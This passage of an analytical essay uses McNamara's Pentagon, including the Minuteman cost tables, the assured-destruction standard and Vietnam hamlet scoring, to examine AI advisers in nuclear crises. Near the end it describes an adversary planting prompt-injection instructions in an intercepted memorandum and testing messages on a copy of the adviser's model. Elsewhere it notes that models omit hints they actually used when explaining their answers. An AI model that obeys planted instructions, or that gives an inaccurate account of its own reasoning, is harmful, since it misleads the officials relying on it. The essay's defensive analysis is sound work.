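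A comparison from 1966 shows the method at its best. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* compares silo-based Minuteman missiles with submarine-based Polaris missiles by their cost over ten years, in millions of dollars per thousand pounds of payload.

| Payload counted | Minuteman II | Polaris A-3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything in the inventory | 4.5 | 14.2 |
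| Only what is on alert and reliable | 6.2 | 31.8 |
| Only what survives a light Soviet attack | 6.9 | 31.8 |
| Only what survives a heavy Soviet attack | 62.0 | 31.8 |

Deterrence depends on the missiles that survive a first strike. Minuteman costs a third as much as Polaris per missile in the inventory, but would cost about twice as much per missile that survives a heavy attack on the silos. The right choice therefore depends on a forecast of the Soviet attack, which accounting can't provide. Anyone who read the table could see where that forecast entered and what would change if it was wrong.

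### How much destruction would deter

McNamara's main objective for nuclear forces was "assured destruction", the ability to destroy an attacker's society even after a surprise attack. To work out how many missiles this required, the analysts needed to know how much destruction was enough. In their 1971 book *How Much Is Enough?*, Enthoven and his colleague K. Wayne Smith wrote that the forces should be able to kill 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, a State Department summary of the book, quotes them calling this standard a "judgment" that McNamara reached and that the president, Congress and apparently the public accepted.

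The analysts then calculated that a retaliatory strike with 100 one-megaton warheads would kill about 37 million people, or 15% of the population, and destroy 59% of industry. With 200 warheads the shares rose to 21% and 72%. The second hundred would thus have killed about 15 million more people, fewer than half as many as the first. In January 1968 McNamara gave Congress figures for larger strikes. Eight hundred warheads would kill 39% of the population and 1,600 would kill 47%, while the destruction of industry levelled off at about 77%. Additional warheads do less damage because the first ones hit the largest cities, leaving only smaller targets.

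This is a sound argument against buying many more warheads, but it can't show how many deaths would deter a Soviet leader. The curve depends on where Soviet people and factories were, while the standard is a claim about how much damage the Politburo could not bear. Because the standard falls close to the bend in the curve, a reader can easily suppose that the analysts calculated it. McNamara may have chosen that level partly because more warheads would have added so little damage beyond it.

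In a private memorandum to Lyndon Johnson in December 1964, since published by the National Security Archive, McNamara acknowledged that nobody could say precisely how much destruction was necessary. He thought it reasonable to assume that killing 25% of the Soviet population and destroying more than two-thirds of Soviet industry would be enough. A few years later the standard for industry had fallen to half. There is no sign that this change was based on new evidence about how much Soviet leaders valued their industry.

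Some public documents kept the caveat too. In January 1968 McNamara still introduced the population figure with "I would judge". But the force levels reached presidents as "requirements", a word *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* had used as early as 1961. Approval by two presidents and Congress gave the levels more authority but added no evidence, since they were all accepting McNamara's judgement. This gradually made his judgement look better supported than it was, though the process was partly open.

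### Twelve hundred Minutemen

In 1963 an official scrutinized one of these requirements, McNamara's proposal for 1,200 Minuteman missiles. McNamara had argued that 950 would give too little assurance. The official's comment, which the Office of the Historian has published without the author's name, gives the Pentagon's estimates of the damage American forces could do to the Soviet Union after a Soviet first strike. The estimates include other weapons as well as Minuteman, so they aren't comparable with the later figures for 100 or 200 warheads.

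| Minuteman missiles | Population killed, expected conditions | Industry destroyed, expected conditions | Population killed, pessimistic assumptions | Industry destroyed, pessimistic assumptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 47% | 57% | 17% | 30% |
| 600 | 59% | 70% | 18% | 32% |
| 950 | 68% | 82% | 25% | 45% |
| 1,200 | 71% | 88% | 30% | 51% |
| 1,400 | 73% | 90% | 33% | 55% |

Under expected conditions, US forces would have been sufficient without any Minutemen. Only pessimistic assumptions could justify the larger force. Under those assumptions, 1,200 missiles would destroy 51% of industry and just pass the 50% test, while 950 would destroy 45% and fail it. If McNamara had judged 45% sufficient, the same calculations would have supported the smaller force, which would have saved about a billion dollars over five years. The official concluded that the arguments did not justify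 1,200 "with any precision".

He then counted the assumptions behind the pessimistic columns and found six, including a Soviet missile defence, more reliable Soviet missiles and less reliable American ones. If each had a 50% chance of being true, all six would be true in only one case in 64, or less than 2% of the time. That figure is probably too low, because the six are not independent. If Soviet missiles proved more reliable than American analysts expected, they would be more likely to prove more accurate too. Even so, he was right that the government was paying for insurance against an unlikely combination, and the 51% did not show how unlikely it was.

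The official also compared three years of proposals. In 1961 the Pentagon justified its missile force by the need to strike Soviet forces in a controlled way, in 1962 by the need to limit damage to the United States, and in 1963 by assured destruction. The proposed total changed little, from 1,987 missiles to 2,163 and then 1,972, although the number of high-urgency Soviet targets fell from 1,225 to 750. He suggested that McNamara might have thought these were the lowest numbers the services would accept. The official expected Enthoven to respond to him by changing the rationale but not the figures.

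If he was right, the number came from bargaining and was justified with analysis afterwards. Similarly, the language model added 36 and 59 one way and then described the method taught in school. In both cases, the explanation is a poor guide to what would change the answer.

In *Memorandum from Maj. Smith to Gen. Taylor, October 21*, Major Smith described a different weakness to General Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military adviser, in 1961. McNamara had shown that the services' proposals would destroy few extra targets for their cost. But he had compared his own force with each service's opening bid, which the services inflated for negotiation, and had ignored the joint proposal that the chiefs had since agreed on. Smith allowed that McNamara might have drafted his paper before the joint proposal arrived. Intentionally or not, McNamara's choice of alternatives made his own force look better,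 and an official who tells an AI adviser which options to compare can bias the comparison in the same way.

### An American idea of unbearable loss

In *An Analysis of "Assured Destruction"*, a Hudson Institute report for the Pentagon, Boylan, Brennan and Kahn (1972) argued that the assured destruction standard also relied on Soviet leaders thinking about deterrence as Washington did, and that Soviet military writing showed no sign of this. They noted that when the United States announced a missile defence for its cities, which should have alarmed Moscow according to American theory, the Soviets treated it as prudent. When Washington redirected the system to protect missile silos, which should have been harmless under the same theory, Soviet commentators began to complain.

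Boylan and colleagues were not neutral. Donald Brennan had opposed the policy for years, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD* (2001) recounts that in 1969 he added the word "mutual" to its name to produce the acronym MAD. By their own account, most of the Soviet complaints were about the American "military-industrial complex", so the episode doesn't prove much about Soviet doctrine. They are on stronger ground with their main point, that deterrence depends on the judgment of a particular leader, who might accept losses that an American planner considers unthinkable or find far smaller losses unbearable. The 20 to 25 percent was an American estimate of what losses would deter another government, and nobody had tested it for mirror-imaging.

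The Soviet Union never attacked, but that doesn't show that the number was right, because a threat to kill 5% of its people might also have been enough. By 1974 James Schlesinger, then defence secretary, thought assured destruction alone was inadequate and wanted options "other than suicide or surrender", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Schlesinger's Limited Nuclear Options* (2006). He was responding to a large Soviet missile build-up, not to any discovery that American planners had misjudged how much loss would deter the Soviet Union.

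### Questions civilians could now ask

The case for systems analysis is that the same official could critique the Minuteman figure in a few pages, because McNamara's staff had written down the pessimistic assumptions and the results for five sizes of force. Enthoven told WGBH, a Boston broadcaster, that before 1961 officers worked out military requirements without considering cost, and the Pentagon's financial controller looked at costs without considering requirements. Civilians were therefore in no position to question how many missiles a general said he needed.

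Enthoven's best example concerned Soviet ground forces. Western planners credited the Soviet Union with about 175 divisions and the United States with 16, without allowing for the difference in their size. But the Soviet army had only about two million men and the American army about one million, or roughly 11,000 soldiers per Soviet division and more than 60,000 per American one, counting support troops. The analysts asked the intelligence agencies to count men, tanks and guns, and concluded that NATO and the Warsaw Pact had about equal numbers of soldiers in central Europe.

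This is Enthoven's account of his own success, and counting men has faults too, since the Soviets could fill out weak divisions with reservists. Still, someone with access to both sides' figures and no loyalty to the army noticed that they were inconsistent, without needing a secret source or a theory of Soviet thinking. Advocates hope that an AI adviser would do this for a president, and language models are fairly good at comparing figures from different files. The missile-gap estimates might have come down sooner if someone with no armed service to defend had challenged each one this way.

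### Scoring hamlets in Vietnam

Critics of McNamara's methods usually point to Vietnam. In January 1967, at McNamara's request, the American mission in Saigon started the Hamlet Evaluation System, which gave a monthly score to every hamlet that a district adviser could assess. The adviser, usually an army officer, graded each hamlet from A (most secure and developed) to E on military, political, economic and social conditions. Hamlets under Viet Cong control had a separate category. Provincial staff reviewed the grades and sent them to Saigon, where a computer compiled them. *Computing Counterinsurgency* (Feichtinger 2022) describes the system as highly controversial even at the time.

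Late in 1967, two months before the Tet offensive, American officials used the scores to tell reporters that about two-thirds of South Vietnam's people lived in reasonably secure areas. Meanwhile, the Simulmatics Corporation, which had simulated American voters by computer for Kennedy's 1960 campaign, was checking for the Army how reliable the grades were. For *Hamlet Evaluation System Study*, Pool, Fowler and colleagues (1968) visited 40 districts and questioned the advisers. In 28 of those districts, Vietnamese students interviewed 543 villagers and 66 hamlet officials. The researchers turned the interviews into grades of their own and compared them with the advisers'. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of grades rose and fell together exactly, and 0 that they were unrelated.

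| Advisers' grades compared with those from | All topics | Security | Development |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hamlet chiefs | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| The study's own analysts | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| Villagers | 0.07 | not compared | not compared |

Pool and colleagues judged the system basically sound for the whole country and for districts, reasonably reliable on trends in security, and questionable for single hamlets. That judgment is more favorable than the table supports, though some of the low figures have explanations other than bad grading. More than 80% of the hamlets were graded B or C, and so little variation makes a strong correlation hard to find. The villagers could comment on only 16 of the 35 topics and may have been careful about what they told strangers. But the interviewers could not safely visit any hamlet graded E or held by the Viet Cong, so nobody checked the grades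 where the war was going worst.

Pool and colleagues also made clear that they were testing whether observers agreed, because there was no independent measure of the truth.

The researchers found no evidence that advisers inflated their grades. Grades did not drift upward during an adviser's tour, and provincial staff denied that they judged officers by whether hamlets improved. That denial is weak evidence, since anyone who did reward good scores would have had reason to hide it. But the command had given no clear rules for judging advisers, and the researchers saw a risk that improving scores might become the standard. They warned that if senior officers stressed the report more, juniors could take it as "a call to show progress". The dispute over enemy numbers that same year shows that such pressure existed higher up.

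Advisers were nonetheless more optimistic overall than the other sources, mainly about development. Shared optimism does more harm in a national figure than in a single grade. If each of some 220 district advisers makes random errors of half a point on the five-point scale, averaging their grades in Saigon reduces the error to about 0.03 of a point. But if every adviser also grades 0.2 too high, the national figure will be 0.2 too high as well, even though it will look far steadier than any hamlet's grade.

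Officers close to the hamlets had little use for the system. At most corps headquarters a major or captain read the report, mainly to prepare briefings. Some staff thought a machine could not give them the information they needed about this kind of war, and others did not trust the grades. More than half of the district advisers wanted to report quarterly or less often, many because a monthly deadline left time only for a superficial job. In five districts the officer had more than 80 hamlets to grade and could hardly have visited them all. In three of those districts his grades were higher than the analysts'. The people in Saigon and Washington, who had done none of the grading, took the totals most seriously.

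When an adviser changed a hamlet's grade, readers could not tell whether the hamlet had changed or the adviser had merely learned more about it. Pool and colleagues proposed marking the second kind of change with an asterisk. An AI adviser's estimates need the same mark. If the Pentagon replaces its model every few months, a rise in the estimated chance of a Chinese attack may result from Beijing's actions or from the new model, and a briefing chart won't show which unless the change is marked.

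Later users thought better of the system than its reputation suggests. Its scores fell after Tet, so it could at least register bad news. Bithorn (2014), in *The Haunting Rhymes of America's Wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan*, wanted the Army to copy it in Afghanistan because commanders there were counting mostly enemy activity. That is a fair argument for measuring more of what matters to villagers, but it leaves open who would measure it.

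### How much the numbers decided

McNamara's reputation for being ruled by numbers comes partly from his own words. In 1962 he told a reporter that every quantitative measure showed the United States was winning in Vietnam. But several historians think the reputation is exaggerated or misleading. Gregory Daddis, in *No Sure Victory* (2011), finds that the command in Saigon collected many measures but never settled which would show whether it was winning. Aurélie Basha i Novosejt, in a 2019 study of McNamara's Vietnam policy, puts more weight on his worry about the cost of the war and his belief that a defence secretary should carry out the president's wishes.

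Enthoven and Smith made a related defence in 1971. They argued that the army and the mission ran the war's reporting systems, that their own office had little part in the main decisions, and that the war suffered from too little analysis. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but there is some support for their view. In May 1967 Enthoven told McNamara that sending more American troops would hardly raise Communist losses, because Communist units could limit their losses by choosing when to fight. This was a good quantitative argument against the command's strategy of wearing the enemy down. McNamara had come to doubt the war by then, but Johnson did not change course until after Tet the following year.

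So McNamara's Pentagon is weaker evidence that leaders defer to numbers than its critics suppose. Kennedy and Johnson seem to have accepted the assured destruction standard because it gave them a defensible place to stop buying missiles, and officials quoted the hamlet scores because they were encouraging. Leaders might well use an AI adviser's figures the same way. If a president had already decided on an air strike and a model agreed with him, he would use its figures to persuade Congress and his allies that the decision rested on more than his own judgement.

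### Asking where a number came from

The official who criticized the figure of 1,200 Minutemen could find six assumptions because people had written them down. He could change one, work out roughly what followed, and expect an answer from Enthoven, whose reputation depended on giving a good one. The services could also argue back, and they eventually hired their own systems analysts to do so. These exchanges took months, which is feasible when preparing a budget but too long for a crisis.

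A language model's assumptions may not be written down anywhere. If a president's staff ask a model how much damage would deter Xi Jinping, it may answer with something close to McNamara's standard, which probably appeared many times in its training data, often without the words "I would judge". If staff ask for its assumptions, they will get a tidy list, but the list may omit whatever actually produced the answer, just as models in Chen's experiments omitted hints they had used. Staff also can't find the author and ask why he chose 20% over 10%.

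The president's staff could regain much of the old advantage of systems analysis by asking the model for a calculation they can run themselves, with assumptions they can change. The table of Minuteman and Polaris costs is a good example to follow. It listed the cost for each kind of Soviet attack, so Johnson could decide which attack to prepare for. This approach would suit questions about fuel, ships and surviving missiles. A calculation about Xi's resolve would still depend on a guess, but the staff could see the guess, change it and tell the president how much the answer moved.

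## Not knowing how far the adversary relies on AI

A president's staff can test their own AI adviser by changing its assumptions, but they can't test an adversary's adviser and may not know whether one exists. The sixth premise of the case for AI advisers is that using them creates no new misperception between the two sides. Jervis gave a reason to doubt this: people tend to see other states' actions as more centralized, coordinated and deliberate than they are. A border unit's mistaken shot or a software fault can look like an order from the leadership.

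### What a president may not know

Suppose Chinese missile launchers leave their bases during a dispute over Taiwan. The American president may not know:

- whether Xi Jinping gets advice from an AI system at all
- how much weight he gives it
- whether a person chose this move, merely approved it, or had no part in it.

Xi could have an excellent AI adviser and ignore it, or he could distrust AI and still receive options his staff drafted with it. His trust may also change over time. Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) argues that people tend to overrate a new technology at first and may underrate it once it has improved. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) says leaders' beliefs about AI's abilities matter as much as the abilities themselves. So the president would have to estimate both how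 good Xi's adviser is and how good Xi thinks it is.

Xi's conduct will also depend on what he thinks the American AI adviser is telling the president. If he wrongly suspects that it has advised the president that he is bluffing, he may make a harsher threat to prove that he is serious. To guess its advice, his officials could question the commercial models that the Pentagon buys, but the president's version would have secret files and different instructions, so they might prepare for advice that the president never received.

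Doubts like these can last for decades. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, which the Soviet Union developed. Once turned on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found one and had lost contact with the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an official in a protected bunker. According to Horowitz, there is still disagreement about how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviets ever fully deployed it. An AI adviser would be easier to hide, because it needs no sensors or bunkers.

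### The automated adversary

In the Carnegie workshop's crisis over Taiwan, the experts considered intelligence that China had taken people out of its decision loop. Chivvis and Kavanagh suggest that a state might do this and let its rivals know, to show that it was committed to escalating. The experts found China's intentions very hard to interpret, because they could no longer tell whether a machine or a person had chosen each move. Chivvis and Kavanagh expect that leaders would usually assume an automated system was behaving as its designers intended, even though a risky move could just as well come from a malfunction.

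It would also be harder to signal restraint to China. In June 2025 Iran answered American air strikes by firing missiles at an American base in Qatar. It gave warning beforehand, nobody died, and Washington took the attack as a sign that Iran wanted to stop. The signal worked because people in Washington asked why the attack had done so little damage. A president who thinks that no person in Beijing will ask that question has less reason to limit an attack.

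The workshop's scenario is an extreme case, because with an AI adviser, a person still interprets the signal. According to Horowitz, China has also said it will keep AI out of key decisions about nuclear weapons, as have France, Britain and the United States. Russia is not on his list. But such statements, like the one by Biden and Xi, leave room for AI advice, and other governments can't easily check whether they are being followed.

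### Accidents involving a rival's machine

Chivvis and Kavanagh support their worry with an experiment that Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022) report in *Algorithms and Influence*. The American national security experts surveyed were more willing to retaliate when an adversary's AI-enabled weapon killed Americans by accident than when only a human operator was involved. Both pairs of researchers take this as a sign that people forgive a machine's error less readily than a person's. But the question described an accident, so the result doesn't show that anyone mistook the error for a deliberate attack.

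A reluctance to forgive may harm crisis diplomacy more than confusion would. A government whose system has killed someone by mistake will want to say so quickly, but the truth may make the other side angrier. That reaction isn't necessarily irrational, because leaders can be blamed for choosing to deploy an unreliable weapon. The experiment did not cover human decisions based on a machine's bad advice, so it is less clear how people would react to those.

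In their other experiment, Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg found that experts were less likely to take military action when AI had analysed the intelligence than when people had. Christopher Whyte of Virginia Commonwealth University ran simulated attacks on emergency and national security professionals. According to the university's Wilder School, they hesitated more and doubted their own abilities more when the attack was wholly AI-driven than when human hackers were behind it. People may therefore hesitate during an AI-driven attack and still want to punish the AI's owner afterwards.

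### Threats that a machine would carry out

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes a nuclear threat more persuasive. Their respondents read a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and Vladimir Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version Putin decides whether to launch, and in the other an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's warning systems detect such an attack.

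| Respondents | Expected chance of Russian nuclear use | Willingness to defy the threat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 800 members of the British public | 12 points higher if automated | Lower if automated (20% strongly opposed defying it, against 11%) |
| About 1,060 members of the public, with milder wording | Higher if automated | No significant difference |
| 117 members of Parliament | No significant difference (39.1% against 38.5%) | Support about 9 points lower if automated |

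The members of Parliament thought the automated threat was no more likely to end in nuclear use, but they were more inclined to back down when faced with it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates for an untested system, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify. Each politician saw both versions of the threat, which may have encouraged them to look for a difference.

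In the scenario, British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed that the system was on. A real president would probably lack such confirmation, and Schwartz and Horowitz accept that doubt could weaken the threat. Their results still give a leader a reason to claim that a machine has removed his choice, whether or not it has. He also has a reason to hide real dependence on AI advice, because rivals could exploit it. A government's statements about its use of AI are therefore poor evidence of how much it relies on AI.

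### Practitioners who didn't know

The most direct test of this uncertainty comes from CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, by Benjamin Jensen, Yasir Atalan and a colleague. In early 2023 they had 29 people, each with at least ten years' experience in national security, advise a fictional nuclear power in a crisis with a nuclear rival. The researchers randomly divided the players into two groups and told only one group how far the rival had built AI into its armed forces and government. Everything else was the same, including the rival's moves, which the researchers had scripted to escalate.

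The groups did not differ significantly in how likely they thought their responses were to cause nuclear escalation, but they responded differently in the last round, after the rival had attacked airfields, ports and early-warning radars with conventional weapons. Players who knew about the rival's AI chose limited strikes, while those who didn't know about it chose a stronger conventional response, which they defended as escalating in order to de-escalate.

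This is weak evidence that uncertainty makes leaders more aggressive. The sample was small, and only this one of the researchers' six or more comparisons was significant. If uncertainty had no effect, six independent comparisons would still produce at least one significant result about 26% of the time. But the players' reasoning makes the result plausible. In the first round, the group that lacked information favoured moderately forceful steps, partly to test the rival's capabilities, while the other group sent more of the mildest signals (10 against 4). The uninformed players also sent extra surveillance forces to find out how the rival was using AI. They feared that the rival would misread this deployment, so trying to reduce the uncertainty could have provoked it.

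### How one precaution comes back as confirmation

In a thought experiment, two rival states, A and B, each have an AI adviser that watches the other's forces. Neither state plans to attack. Both advisers use the invented figures from the earlier example of an alert. They start with a 5% chance that the other state plans to attack, and they assume that an attacker would show a given sign of readiness 80% of the time and a frightened but peaceful state 20% of the time. Each new sign therefore multiplies an adviser's estimate of the odds of an attack by four.

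1. B puts some missile crews on alert as a precaution. A's adviser raises its estimate to 17%.
2. A's president sends his bombers to scattered airfields, so that one strike can't destroy them all. B's adviser raises its estimate to 17%.
3. B moves its missile launchers out of their bases. A's adviser now estimates 46%.
4. A sends more submarines to sea, and B's adviser also reaches 46%.
5. B takes warheads out of storage, and A's adviser reaches 77%.

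A's adviser has treated B's three moves as separate warnings, but the last two were replies to A. A peaceful B is much more likely to raise its readiness just after A has done so, perhaps 70% of the time, so each reply should multiply the odds by only 80/70, or about 1.14.

| A's estimate that B plans an attack | After B's first move | After its second | After its third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
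| Ignoring A's own moves | 17% | 46% | 77% |
| Allowing for A's own moves | 17% | 19% | 22% |

The 70% depends on who in B interprets A's moves. A calm official might recognize that A scattered its bombers as a precaution, so a peaceful B would respond only 20% of the time. A leader who follows an alarmist adviser might respond 90% of the time. If A's president thinks the two cases are equally likely, he should use the average, 55%, and B's response multiplies the odds of a planned attack by about 1.5. If he assumes that a calm person is in charge, he will multiply them by four. A president who is unsure about the adversary's adviser should therefore be less sure that a menacing move means a planned attack. This shouldn't reassure him, though, because a peaceful B whose adviser reports a 46% chance that A will attack may strike first out of fear.

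A person could break the loop at several points. Before the second step, A's president could telephone B's leader and ask about the alert. At the second step, B's staff could remember that their own alert came first, which would justify an estimate of only about 6%. At the third step, an officer in A could keep the estimate from rising so much by asking what B had just seen A do. A's adviser could do the same if it had records of A's own movements, but governments often keep those from the people who analyse the adversary. In 1983 many American officials couldn't match Soviet moves with their own side's secret activity.

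Two staffs without AI could make the same mistake, but AI would let them make it faster. A percentage that rises at every step also looks as if the system is learning from new evidence.

In the argument about synthetic foresight, another loop can arise without any error of arithmetic. A model repeatedly generates scenarios of a Chinese missile strike, planners write the strike into their contingency plans, and forces deploy to meet it. Chinese planners, using their own models, then interpret those deployments as preparation for an attack. One suggested reason why models would keep generating worst-case scenarios is that scholars write more about escalation than about crises that subsided. The CSIS game couldn't have produced such a loop, because the rival's moves did not depend on what the players did. In Payne's tournament, models played against each other and nearly every game reached nuclear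 signalling, but each model acted on its own forecasts without a person deciding how to respond to them.

### Deceiving the adviser

An adversary may also try to mislead an AI adviser. The Soviets deceived American analysts in 1962 without knowing exactly how those analysts would reason. If Beijing knew which model the president's staff used, its officers could buy access to the same model, or download it if the developer had released it, and test messages and descriptions of troop movements on it until it gave the answer they wanted. The Soviets had no such way to test messages on Llewellyn Thompson, who advised Kennedy on the Soviet Union. Beijing's tests would be less reliable, though not useless, because its officers would lack the secret files and instructions given to the president's model.

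The adversary might want the adviser to report calm before an attack, or to report danger to frighten the president into a concession. Horowitz warns that third parties as well as adversaries might hack or spoof early-warning algorithms. Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document and the model follows them as if they came from its user. An adversary could plant such instructions in a memorandum it expects the other side to intercept.

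Experienced officials find such deception attractive. In the CSIS game, players who knew about the rival's AI discussed ways to spoof and confuse the applications that helped its leaders analyse the crisis. They hoped to gain an advantage without escalating, but a spoofed AI adviser might report an attack that wasn't happening. Some players in the other group noticed that cutting the rival's communications was also dangerous, because its models would go on giving advice based on outdated information.

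Schwartz and Horowitz cite wargames by Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues (2023) in which many players who could exploit a cyber weakness in a rival's nuclear command system did so. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups with that ability launched a nuclear attack. Because the weaknesses were in command systems, these figures are weak evidence of how often anyone would attack an AI adviser.

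Fear of deception can do harm even when there is none. On 27 October 1962, Kennedy had to decide which of Khrushchev's two messages to answer. A president with an AI adviser might also wonder whether the more hopeful message had been written to influence the AI. His staff could remove each source in turn to see whether the adviser's conclusion depended on one the adversary could have planted.

### Predictability and disclosure

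AI advisers could instead make the two sides easier to predict. If both used similar models, each could ask its own how the other would probably interpret a movement of bombers, and avoid the movements that looked most hostile. CSIS adds that an algorithm trained on past crises would treat war as unlikely, because wars are rare. That is a fair expectation of a statistical program trained on a representative record, but less so of language models, which have escalated readily in several simulations. Similar models may also share a mistake, in which case each leader could correctly predict the other's alarm even though neither had reason for it.

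Governments could also disclose something about their AI advisers. The uninformed players in the CSIS game wanted each side to understand the other's AI, and CSIS proposes discussing "open algorithms" as a new subject for arms control. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, suggests that sharing information and giving notice about AI systems could make unintended conflict less likely, though it doesn't consider this a complete solution. Horowitz proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement that Washington and Moscow signed in 1972.

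The naval agreement concerned the conduct of ships, which both navies could watch. An adviser's use leaves much less to observe. Chivvis and Kavanagh say that any agreement on AI would need a way to establish compliance, but they don't propose one. What a rival could check depends on what a government discloses:

| Disclosure | What a rival could check | What would remain unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
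| A promise that people approve every launch | Very little | Whether they understand what they approve |
| A copy of the adviser for testing | How that copy answers test questions | Whether the leader uses that copy, with which files, and whether he listens |
| An explanation after an accident | Whether it fits the visible events | Whether the records are genuine |
| Advance notice of an exercise or alert | Whether forces move as announced | Whether the exercise is cover for an attack |

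Giving a rival a copy of the adviser would also help the rival rehearse deceptions. Publishing a list of the movements the adviser treats as serious would carry a similar risk, because the rival could prepare for war while staying just short of each one.

Advance notice of military movements would probably do more good than disclosure about software. Satellites can check much of what is announced, and the notice gives the other side's staff and machines a peaceful explanation before the movements start. In the thought experiment, if B had told A about its alert a day earlier and kept to what it had announced, A's adviser would have had little reason to raise its estimate, and the president might have left his bombers where they were.
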